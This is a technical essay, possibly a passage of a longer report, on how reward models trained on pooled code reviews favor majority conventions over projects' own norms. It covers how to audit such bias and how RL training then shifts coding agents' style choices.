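*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on pairs of responses in which either one could be better, depending on a stated context. Without the context, all the models chose correctly about 50% of the time. Existing models were right in 68% to 93% of cases when given a one-sentence criterion, and in 63% to 81% when given a description of the situation from which they had to infer the criterion. This difference matters for code because "this project returns `Err`" is a criterion, while a page of surrounding functions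 is closer to a situation. A 7-billion-parameter model that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned on such reversals reached 98.5% with criteria and 96.2% with situations, so the existing models' lower accuracy seems to be due more to training than to any basic limit.

Pitis and colleagues also told the models that poor responses should get the higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with people's ordinary preferences most of the time. UltraRM, a dedicated reward model, still agreed with them on 72% of pairs from a public chatbot comparison site, compared with 77% when given no instruction. A reward model trained on enough data can keep applying a learned preference even when told that it does not apply.

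Irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to use. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), Ghate, Liu and colleagues gave six models a profile of a user and asked which of two responses that user would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile of about 200 value statements and four style statements, and more than 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. The 99% is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only conversations that a strong model had judged perfectly from the relevant statements alone. But both conditions used the same pairs, so the drop of about 25 points still reflects the difficulty of finding the relevant statements. A contribution guide that mentions error handling once in 200 lines poses a similar problem.

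Newer models still have this difficulty. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each called for one of four styles of answer. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best model picked the right answer in 70% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and ranked it first among all four about 49% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Some prompts were coding tasks, but the answers differed in formality, length and similar features, not in coding conventions.

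A model can also benefit from context for the wrong reason. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes reward models that receive examples of a user's past choices. The examples improved accuracy, but swapping their "chosen" and "rejected" labels rarely changed the models' predictions. The paper suggests that the models may rely on shortcuts, such as what the user had asked about before. A code reward model shown a project's past reviews might similarly learn from them that the project is a web service, then score `find_user` by the norms of most web services, regardless of what the reviewers had asked for.

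None of these experiments involved scoring code against a project's norms, and there is some reason for optimism about code. Neighboring functions show the norm in the same form as the code being judged, so the model doesn't have to keep track of "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues tested almost always copied such examples. But those agents were writing code, and reward models are trained differently. If the training data rarely contain two similar functions whose ranking reverses when the surrounding code changes, training does little to teach the model to use that code.

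### Three styles and the Borda count

A function can also report a missing user by returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing". With three or more styles, a pooled model can give the top score to a style that most projects do not rank first, even if all projects hold their preferences equally strongly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, after an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option:

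Borda(a) = average over the other options b of P(a beats b)

If option *a* has a higher Borda count than option *b*, it gets a higher score, and the reverse. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give each option any score it likes. The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the predicted win rates of each option must add up to its actual win rates:

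Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count, apart from a constant. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so the option with the larger Borda count must have the larger score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to AI training, traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

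Call raising an exception A, returning `None` B, and returning `Ok` or `Err` C. Suppose, in a different pool from before, that 55% of projects rank the styles A, C, B and 45% rank them C, B, A. Suppose also that every project supplies equally many comparisons and always follows its ranking. The win rates are:

| Style | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raise an exception | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
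| B: return `None` | 0.45 | – | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| C: return `Ok` or `Err` | 0.45 | 1.00 | – | 1.45 |

C gets the highest score because no project ranks it last, even though 55% of projects rank A first and A beats each of the others head to head. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), the head-to-head winner is guaranteed to have the highest Borda count only if the preferences have a regular structure, such as the one the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and these preferences don't. Solving the equations puts C 0.53 above A, which implies that C wins 63% of comparisons between them, but it actually wins 45%. The scores generally cannot match all three win rates because three scores have only two independent gaps between them.

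Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable options over those with narrower majority support. For code, it would favor styles that few reviewers object to. This could even help a minority norm if it is most other projects' second choice.

The result also depends on which comparisons are in the data. Without `None` in the example, A leads C by 55 to 45, a gap of +0.20. Adding `None` makes C the winner, even though no project ranks `None` first. Review data doesn't sample all pairs evenly, because its comparisons come from what contributors submit and reviewers then correct. If contributors to these projects rarely return `None`, the data will contain few of the easy wins that put C on top. The theorem shows what can happen, but predicting the ranking from a particular set of reviews requires counting the pairs in it.

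Near-duplicates distort the ranking in a similar way. If we add a fourth style, returning `False`, that every project treats just like returning `None`, C has two easy opponents. Its average win rate rises from 0.73 to 0.82, while A's stays at 0.55. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, along with a remedy that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives. The remedy needs a measure of how similar two options are, which is difficult for code because two versions may differ by one word and still require callers to handle failure in completely different ways.

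*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) derives a share of the data above which the learned ranking exactly matches one group's ranking. The formula gives one half for two styles, in line with the earlier result, and two thirds for the three styles above. The Borda counts also give two thirds. If exception projects make up a share m, A scores 2m and C scores 2 − m, so A leads once m passes 2/3. The 55% majority is therefore too small to impose its whole ranking, but a 90% majority would be large enough. In the worst case the threshold for n styles is (n − 1)/n, so with ten styles a group might need more than 90% of the data to be certain of imposing its ranking.

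More reassuringly, Lin and Brown also prove that in their setting, where users have different goals but all want to avoid unsafe behavior, a reward learned from unlimited data ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. They checked both results on simulated robots, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward ranked safe movements above unsafe ones, but it also overrated the movements that the large group liked. Similarly, a code reward model would probably penalize a `find_user` that returns the wrong user, which every project would reject, and be biased only where projects differ.

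Some developers replace the mixed judgments on each pair with the majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the result then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. A wins two, C wins one and B wins none, so A comes first. This procedure does learn the majority's preference, but it deletes the evidence of disagreement. In the 90/10 example, it would turn an 86% preference for exceptions into a unanimous one.

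### Sparse data and limited models

Real reward models meet none of the theorem's assumptions. Review data are finite, and the part from which a model could learn minority norms is especially small. In the 90/10 example, about 125 of 1,000 comparisons about error handling would include the import, enough to establish that `Err` is the better choice when the import appears. With 100 comparisons, only 12 or 13 would include it, and that sample would favor the wrong choice about one time in six by chance. A large language model may already associate result types with returning errors, which would help, but it would learn little from the reviews themselves.

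A reward model's accuracy depends on which differences its training pairs cover, as well as on how many pairs there are. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four chat datasets and tested them all on the same comparisons. The dataset that best covered the differences in the test gave 78.4% accuracy, although its reward gaps were the smallest of the four. A dataset with larger gaps and poorer coverage gave 74.0%. The dataset with the largest gaps and the second-best coverage gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%. A review dataset full of renamed variables could likewise leave a model with large reward gaps on naming and almost none on error handling.

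The Bradley–Terry model may also fit follow-up edits poorly. Pukdee and colleagues show that it can represent the preferences whenever the preferred and rejected versions are independent draws for a given input. An edited version depends on the version it came from, which they identify as a sign that the model may not fit. With only two versions, the model still fits because a single gap between scores can match any preference rate. With three or more, more data may not remove the misfit. In a simulation with preferences that no set of scores could reproduce, the predicted preference rates were still off by 0.066 on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 0.028 when a fit was possible. Even so, edits are probably the best training data for style.

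A reward model that cannot score every option independently may get even unanimous preferences wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, every annotator prefers one response but the trained model ranks the other higher, because the weights that best fit the remaining comparisons reverse that pair. The proof does not establish how common such cases are, and modern reward models are far more flexible. Still, it weakens the reassurance from Lin and Brown's result, which assumes unlimited data, so even a norm that all projects share needs testing in practice.

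Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters. In a project that handles failures with `Err`, an uncaught exception may crash a service, while an unneeded `Err` in a project that uses exceptions may take up ten minutes of a reviewer's time, yet each counts as one comparison in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are. They propose models that output a range of scores to flag such disagreement.

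Collecting more comparisons from the same source can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild assumptions. Projects often provide hundreds each. A builder who records which project each pair came from can see that some projects nearly always choose `Err` and others almost never do. Without those labels, the builder sees only an 86% preference for exceptions.

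## Testing a reward model for bias against minority norms

An auditor who knows which project each pair of code versions came from can check whether a reward model scores the version that follows the project's norm higher. Treating that version as correct makes sense only for norms that a contributor ought to follow, so the auditor has to decide which norms those are, preferably before seeing any scores.

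### Which norms deserve deference

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Do the project's documents or settings state the norm, or does its code follow it consistently?
2. Does the norm serve a purpose?
3. Does it harm users or weaken security?
4. Do the maintainers still want it?

To identify a project's norms, an auditor can follow the method of He and colleagues, who used documentation, configuration, source code and tests to establish the norms behind their 121 coding tasks and recorded when each norm applies. If a norm isn't written down, the auditor can count how often the code follows it. A project where 95 of the 100 functions that can fail return `Err` has a convention, while one where only 60 do probably never settled on one. Any cutoff between those figures is arbitrary, so the auditor should fix it in advance.

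Counting how often a pattern appears doesn't show why it is common. Google's *Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter on how its engineers learn from each other, describes "parroting", where people copy code without understanding it, and "haunted graveyards", code that people avoid changing for fear of breaking something. Both can make a pattern very consistent, so the auditor also needs to check what purpose the pattern serves and consult the maintainers.

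A norm can serve its purpose just by being shared, so the auditor should not require it to be better than the alternatives. LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools written mostly in C++, limits lines of code to 80 columns. Its developers concede that the number is somewhat arbitrary and argue only that a project has to pick one. Van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan (2001), in *PEP 8*, likewise recommend neither single nor double quotes for Python strings and tell programmers to pick a rule and stick to it.

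Returning error values passes all four questions in many projects. LLVM bans C++ exceptions to keep its programs small. Google's C++ style guide advises against them because most of Google's existing C++ code is not prepared for exceptions, and converting it would be slow and error-prone. A Python project that returns `Err` may have equally practical reasons. The harm question still needs checking, because if a caller ignores the result of `save_user(user)`, the error goes unnoticed. If the project's tools or reviewers catch such calls, the norm deserves deference.

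Silently swallowed exceptions are different:

```python
try:
    charge_card(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If the payment fails here, the program carries on as though it had succeeded. A project might do this in every module, and its maintainers might defend it as a way to keep the program running. This is reasonable in some places, such as sending usage statistics, where a failure should not interrupt a customer. But as a general rule it hides failures that users need to know about, and a "yes" to the third question should be enough to rule a norm out. Google's review guidance, according to the copy that Slab hosts, sets a similar limit: a reviewer may ask for consistency with the existing code as long as this doesn't worsen the overall health of the system.

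The audit should still include test cases where the surrounding code swallows exceptions, with the version that reports the failure as the correct answer. A reward model that gives higher scores to any code resembling its surroundings would pass every test of a legitimate minority norm but fail these cases.

The hardest of the three cases is an outdated naming scheme. Suppose an old Python library gives its methods names like `getUser`, while the community now writes `get_user`. Van Rossum and colleagues prefer internal consistency in existing libraries and recommend the current names for new modules. They also warn against breaking compatibility just to follow their style guide, and renaming a public method would do that. But they also describe old code that breaks the guidelines as a chance to clean up.

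LLVM is partway through changing its naming convention. The newer convention does not yet cover code that predates it. LLVM's developers want the whole codebase to follow it eventually, but they refuse patches that do large-scale reformatting of existing code. A contributor who is already changing a class may rename its methods, preferably in a separate commit.

The old names can be right in one file and wrong in the next, so an auditor should record two norms with different scopes. If the maintainers are partway through a migration and would accept either name, a pair comparing the two has no right answer, and the auditor should leave it out of the accuracy figures.

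### The argument for common standards

One objection to deferring to project norms is that a reward model that favors a common practice may be spreading what most projects have learned. A small project may have no reviewer who knows why a swallowed exception is dangerous. Common standards also make unfamiliar projects easier for newcomers to read. According to TechTarget's *Follow Google's lead with programming style guides*, Google's guides are meant to get the Python expert, the inexperienced developer and the engineer who keeps the service running to work in the same way. This reduces flexibility, since the rules may keep the expert from using new language features.

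Pooling also averages out reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a small project supplies only five comparisons about error handling, and its reviewers make the choice they would endorse on reflection 70% of the time. In 16% of such projects, most of the five comparisons will be wrong. Pooling comparisons from 100 projects that share the norm nearly eliminates this risk.

These are good reasons to pool projects that agree, but when projects disagree, averaging removes local norms along with reviewers' mistakes. Pooling also helps newcomers less than it seems to, because they have to work with the project's existing code. If one function raises an exception among fifty that return `Err`, a newcomer has to learn two conventions, and a bug is likely.

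Google's standards apply within one organization, which can set and enforce them. Schwartz, in *Style Guides and Rules*, a chapter on Google's practice, compares the company's rules to laws, which engineers may disregard only with approval. Someone at Google can approve an exception or change the rule. A reward model trained on reviews by people outside the project applies a rule that nobody in the project chose, and the project's members have no way to ask for an exception.

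The maintainers are better placed to decide because they will fix and extend the code for years. Google separates the two judgments. Its engineers check whether a change is correct, and the code's owners must separately approve it. Van Rossum and colleagues likewise give a project's own guide precedence over PEP 8. They rank consistency within a project above consistency with PEP 8, and consistency within a single module or function above both. Anyone who thinks a project should switch to exceptions can propose the switch, but an unrelated bug fix is the wrong place to start it.

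The case for common standards is strongest where a project's norm does harm or where the project has no norm. In a new project, the majority's style is a sensible default, and an audit should not count a preference for that style as overriding a project norm.

### How much experts disagree

The argument about noise depends on how much programmers' judgments vary. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues measured this for matters of taste in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (May 2026). They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The two snippets in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect: how heavily the code is commented, how far it is divided into functions, how much computation it needs, or how readable it is.

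The researchers hired 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering, all of whom had passed a test on telling the alternatives apart. Three of these experts rated each pair of snippets by which one they would choose in their daily work, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Two people choosing among the six ratings at random would differ by 1.94. The gap between experts was 1.49 points for readability and 1.93 for commenting, almost exactly the random figure. The comparison is rough because the experts did not use all six ratings equally often, but it suggests that they agreed very little about what makes good comments.

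Mokhova and colleagues also tested 13 language models. They first asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two code snippets that matched the descriptions. A model with a stable preference should make the same choice both times. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, did so in only 25% of cases. Qwen3-8B did so in 90%, but only because it kept choosing the option in the same position. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same content as before.

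Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale. Four of them leaned heavily toward the ends of the scale. GPT-5-mini spread its ratings much as the experts did, but on individual pairs it was still 1.85 points away from the experts' average rating. The closest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was 1.25 points away, and the furthest was DeepSeek-GRM-16B, at 1.89, even though its developers built it to judge responses. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.74 points between experts, because an average of three ratings lies closer to the middle than a single rating does. A model can therefore be nearer to the average than two experts are to each other without predicting either expert's ratings well. A fairer test would measure each expert's distance from the average of the other two.

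Some of the disagreement came from missing context. The researchers examined 20 pairs on which GPT-5-mini and at least one expert disagreed. The model's judgments, like those of some experts, relied on assumptions about the missing context, such as that inputs would be small or that average speed mattered more than worst-case speed.

The experts never saw a project, so their differences may reflect personal taste, habits from their workplaces or different guesses about how the code would be used. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers reported that all four qualities depend partly on a project's requirements, but the main study did not vary those requirements. The main study provides good evidence that no single score can match every expert, and that the models it tested, none of them the newest, often misjudge experts' preferences in particular cases. It cannot show whether a model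 penalizes minority norms, because that would require placing each pair in a project with norms to follow, and the study did not do this.

### Pairs that differ in one norm

A good test pair has two versions that behave identically and differ in only one norm. This is easy to arrange for naming but needs some care for error handling, because an exception is a bug in a project whose callers expect `Err`, and a reward model might score that version lower for being broken.

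The auditor can avoid this by using a new function and its only caller. In one version, `find_user` raises an exception and the caller catches it. In the other, it returns `Err` and the caller checks for it. Both versions show the same "not found" page to a visitor who asks for a missing user, and one set of tests can confirm that both work.

Everything else about the versions should match, because superficial differences can determine the result. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested language models that grade code in five programming languages. The models typically gave functionally equivalent programs higher grades when they had longer variable names or comments vouching for the code's correctness.

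Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a similar reliance on appearances when they asked models which of two programs was their own. Across 14 combinations of models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. They then removed comments, descriptions and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names. The programs passed the tests as often as before, but accuracy fell to about chance in ten of the twelve results they rechecked. In the other two, it followed a remaining difference in length.

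The same cleaning would suit pairs about error handling but not pairs about naming, where it would erase the norm being tested. Barkhordar and Thapa also scored simple rules, such as "choose the longer program", on the same pairs, and an auditor should too. If "choose the shorter version" predicts the reward model's choices as well as "choose the exception" does, the auditor cannot tell from these pairs whether the model favors shorter code or exceptions.

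A reward model's score can also depend on who wrote the code. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models systematically raise or lower the scores of answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. If people wrote all the exception versions and a language model converted them to `Err`, a difference in scores might reflect the language model's style rather than the error-handling norm. Converting half the pairs from exceptions to `Err` and the other half from `Err` to exceptions balances this out.

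Some differences are part of the norm itself. The `Err` version of `find_user` is ten characters longer than the other because of its wrappers, and no cleaning can remove them. The remedy is to place the same two versions in two projects with opposite norms. Let g₁ be the score of the exception version minus the score of the `Err` version in a project that raises exceptions, and g₂ the same difference in a project that returns `Err`. Then define

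lean = (g₁ + g₂) / 2

response = (g₁ − g₂) / 2

The lean is the part of the model's preference for exceptions that is the same in both projects, whether it comes from the majority's norm or from a bias toward shorter code. The response is how far the score gap shifts toward each project's own norm. The gap in favor of exceptions is g₁ = lean + response in the project that uses them and g₂ = lean − response in the project that avoids them, so the model ranks both pairs correctly only if the response is larger than the absolute value of the lean. With a lean of 1.5 and a response of 0.8, for instance, the gaps are +2.3 and +0.7, and the model scores the exception higher in both projects even though its scores shift with the project.

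The two projects can both be real, or one can be a copy of the other in which the auditor has rewritten the neighboring functions to follow the opposite norm. Using a copy isolates the norm, since two real projects also differ in subject, age and much else, but the rewritten code may look slightly unnatural. A model that does well on pairs of real projects and badly on pairs with a copy is probably relying on something other than the norm. Real projects should also be absent from the training data, since the model may otherwise have memorized their reviewers' choices.

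Finally, someone who knows the project should confirm the answers. Pitis and colleagues had people check 100 pairs from each of their two sets of context-dependent chat responses, without showing them the intended answers. The checkers agreed with those answers in 97% and 95% of cases. Project norms with exceptions may well produce more disagreement, and pairs on which the maintainers disagree should not count against a reward model.

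### Scoring with and without the project

The auditor then scores each pair several times, changing only what the model sees of the project:

| Input besides the two versions | What the score helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Which style the model favors by default |
| Neighboring functions | Whether it can infer the norm from code |
| One sentence that states the norm | Whether it follows a norm when told |
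| Neighboring functions rewritten to the opposite norm | Whether the norm itself drives the score |

If a reward model is given only two versions of the same code, the difference between their scores is the same whichever project the code is assigned to. When two projects have opposite norms, the model therefore ranks the pair correctly for one and incorrectly for the other, so its accuracy across both is 50%, barring ties. It can only exceed 50% by using context about the project.

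If a model improves when given a sentence stating the norm but not when given neighboring functions, it can apply the norm but fails to infer it. A developer could then help by stating the norm in the input. If even the sentence has little effect, the model needs different training. The most important result is the one for the input the model will receive in actual use, because a model that needs the norm stated will still penalize code that follows it if the system never includes that statement.

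The last row is necessary because context can help a model for the wrong reason. *Using Context Is Not Enough* found that reversing the labels on a user's past choices changed only 14% of the predictions that had been correct. The equivalent test for code switches the surrounding functions from `Err` to exceptions and measures the share of correct rankings that reverse, which would ideally be 100%.

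The auditor can also test whether a style preference outweighs correctness. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, giving them a correct answer in a short and a long form alongside a wrong answer. An older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, had acquired the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. A code audit could pair a correct `Err` version with an exception version that contains a small bug, and place both in an `Err` project. If the buggy version scores higher, the preference for exceptions is strong enough to matter in training. The overcorrection in the newer models is also a reason to repeat the whole audit, including the majority projects, after any attempt to fix the model.

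### Accuracy by norm group

Suppose an audit covers 180 projects that raise exceptions and 20 that return `Err`, with ten pairs from each. The reward model ranks 95% of the pairs correctly in the first group and 5% in the second:

| Group | Projects | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception projects | 180 | 1,800 | 1,710 | 95% |
| `Err` projects | 20 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
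| All | 200 | 2,000 | 1,720 | 86% |

The first model's overall accuracy of 86% hides its poor performance on the `Err` projects. A second model that scored 84% in both groups would rank lower on a leaderboard, though it would be far better for the `Err` projects and only somewhat worse for the rest. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the first model's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing.

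Breaking the results down further helps only if the groups separate projects with different norms. Code benchmarks usually report accuracy by quality criterion and programming language, as Themis's does with five criteria and eight languages. If minority projects supplied a tenth of the pairs in each of those 40 combinations, and the model treated them as in the example, accuracy would be about 86% in every combination and the bias would not be visible. Grouping by language does help when a norm belongs to a whole language, as returning errors does in Go, but Python projects that return `Err` are averaged with all the other Python projects.

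A benchmark can include context without testing whether a model uses it. Pitis and colleagues tested their models on Preference Bench, an existing set of chat comparisons with written criteria. One reward model chose correctly in 89% of cases without the criteria and 91% with them. The criteria rarely changed which response was better, so a model could ignore them and still do well. A code benchmark would have the same flaw if it supplied the surrounding files but nearly all of its projects followed the majority norm.

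The override rate is the share of pairs in minority projects where the model scores the majority's style higher. In the example, it is 190 out of 200, or 95%. With only two styles, it equals the minority group's error rate. If there is a third style, such as returning `None`, the two rates can differ, because preferring `None` in an `Err` project is an error but doesn't favor the majority's style. The override rate excludes norms that failed the legitimacy questions. The average reward gap should be reported with it, because other qualities of the code can easily outweigh a small gap.

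An audit of many norms should also report the model's accuracy on the norm where it does worst. When each norm has few projects, this figure tends to be too low. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten norms, and each norm is tested on 20 projects that the model gets either entirely right or entirely wrong, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 66% by chance alone. To avoid this bias, the auditor can use half of each norm's projects to find the worst norm and the other half to measure the model's accuracy on it.

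### Counting projects, not pairs

The 200 minority pairs in the example come from only 20 projects, so they are not independent. The ten pairs from each project share its norm and much of its surrounding code, so if the model ranks one of them wrongly, it will probably rank most of the others wrongly too. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9% for the minority group's accuracy. But if all ten correct rankings came from one project, the evidence is one success in 20, and the interval runs from nearly 0% to 25%.

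A common way to estimate the uncertainty in the reward model's accuracy is to bootstrap by project. The auditor draws 20 times at random from the 20 minority projects, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs from each project drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. The auditor does the same for the majority projects. Forks of one codebase, or projects from one company with one style guide, should be drawn together as a single unit.

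Mokhova and colleagues resampled individual code pairs. This was reasonable for a study with no projects, although it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of experts. In an audit of project norms, resampling pairs would make the results look much more certain than they are.

The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when there are few projects. If the model failed on every pair in all 20 minority projects, every resample would show a 0% success rate, and the interval would have no width. An exact calculation that treats each project as one success or failure still allows for a true success rate as high as 17%.

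More pairs from the same projects add little. If m is the number of pairs per project and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from one project, then n pairs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 minority pairs are worth about 36. An auditor who can afford 1,000 minority pairs could take 50 from each of 20 projects, which would be worth about 39 independent pairs, or ten from each of 100 projects, which would be worth about 182.

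## What training on the reward does to an agent's code

How much a biased reward model changes an agent's code depends on the size of the bias, how the agent writes code before training, and how strongly training keeps it close to those habits. In reinforcement learning, one formula combines all three factors.

### Reward against the starting model

If a policy trains on a learned score alone, it can drift toward code unlike anything the reward model has seen, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard quantity that training tries to maximize:

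E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the task and whatever the agent can see of the project, y is the code it writes, and r is the reward. The policy writes y with probability π(y|x), and the starting model with probability π_ref(y|x). The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the code that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy writes more code that the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

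The best possible policy under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. So each version's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

With two versions of `find_user`, this is easy to derive. Let p be the probability that the agent raises an exception, p₀ the same probability before training, and g the reward gap in favor of the exception. Apart from a constant, the objective is

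p·g − β·[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Its slope is zero when

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + g/β

Training therefore adds g/β to the log-odds of the exception. If β is large, the agent codes much as it did before training, but if β is small, even a modest gap g largely determines its choice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that a β of 0.001 effectively leaves a single solution. Xiao and colleagues note that with no KL penalty, even a 51% to 49% preference would make the policy choose the majority's option every time.

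Only the ratio g/β matters, so β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If the quality score makes up half of the total reward and both versions pass the tests, the effective gap is g/2.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the policy samples responses, receives rewards and updates step by step, since nobody can list every possible response. Developers may also stop early. The formula gives the direction of training and its end point, but an agent may finish well short of that point.

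### The running example after training

Recall that the reward model fitted to the 90/10 pool, with no clue to the project, learned a gap of +1.82 in favor of exceptions everywhere. Suppose that the starting agent can tell the projects apart. It reads the surrounding code and follows the local style 80% of the time in both kinds of project, which means that it raises exceptions in 20% of cases in `Err` projects and 80% in exception projects. (The 80% is invented, like the pool.) The optimal policy then behaves as follows:

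| β | Exceptions in `Err` projects | Exceptions in exception projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 2 | 38% | 91% | 53 points |
| 1 | 61% | 96% | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost none |

Each exception in the second column is an override, since the project's norm requires `Err`. At β = 0.5, the agent overrides the norm in 90% of cases, whereas before training it followed the norm in 80%. The last column shows homogenization. Training pushes the agent toward exceptions equally strongly in both kinds of project, but the rate in exception projects was already near its maximum, so the gap between the two shrinks.

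Weighted by the 90/10 split, the share of cases in which the agent follows the local norm rises from 80% to 90%. The exception projects gain 19 points and carry 90% of the weight, so the average hides a 70-point loss in the other projects. A developer who watched only the average would think that training had gone well.

How often the trained agent still returns `Err` depends heavily on how consistently it followed the existing code before training. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested did so in 359 of 360 runs. An agent that started out equally consistent would raise exceptions in about 10% of the cases that call for `Err` at β = 0.5, and in half of them at a β of about 0.31. At 0.1, it would hardly ever return `Err`. Greater consistency before training gives some protection, but a low enough β would overcome any fixed level of compliance.

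Some proposed fixes for lost variety would not help here. Xiao and colleagues worry that the starting model's biases distort the result, so they replace the penalty with one that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. In their experiment with the language model Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by about 29%. Applied perfectly to `find_user`, the method would make the agent raise exceptions in 86% of cases in every project, because that is the pooled preference. The differences between projects would disappear because, in this example, only the starting model reflects the local norm, and the method removes its influence.

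GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that the policy gives all the good answers equally often. If both styles counted as good, the agent would use each one half the time in every project. That is more variety within a project than any maintainer wants, and the code would still not differ between projects. Both methods suit questions with several acceptable answers, but `find_user` has only one once the project is known.

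### How an agent loses a norm it was following

The formula compares the start of training with the end, but the loss happens in small steps along the way. These steps are easy to follow in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares a group of the policy's attempts at the same task. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) uses the usual rule, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

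Suppose the agent attempts `find_user` five times in an `Err` project. All five pass the tests. Four return `Err`, and one raises an exception and scores 1.82 higher. The mean is 0.364 above the `Err` score, and the standard deviation is 0.728. The exception gets a normalized score of (1.82 − 0.364)/0.728 = +2.0, and each of the others gets −0.5. Training therefore makes the attempt that broke the norm more likely and the four that followed it less likely.

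Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it cancels out the size of the gap. If the exception had scored only 0.01 higher than the others, the results would still be +2.0 and −0.5. A reward model that slightly prefers exceptions therefore affects training as much as one that strongly prefers them, as long as nothing else distinguishes the attempts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it, gives this as a reason for leaving the division out. Cursor found that when all attempts are equally correct, the division massively upweights small behavioral differences.

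Testing the code first does not prevent this. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends using passing tests as the main reward wherever tests exist. It gives learned preferences a secondary role and, where possible, applies them only to code that passes. This rules out elegant code that doesn't work, but not a working `find_user` in the wrong style.

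An agent that almost always follows a project's `Err` convention is also less likely to be trained out of it. If all five attempts in a group return `Err`, they don't differ in error handling, so the group provides no training signal about it. This happens in about a third of groups when the agent complies 80% of the time, and in almost 99% when it complies 359 times in 360. However, the same network is also trained on projects that use exceptions, and that training may affect how it handles errors in `Err` projects.

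A similar loss has appeared outside code. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. The tests required a model to set aside its general expectations and adapt to examples in its input, for instance by predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. The tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, examples in the input helped the models about as much after tuning as before, or more. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to overcome.

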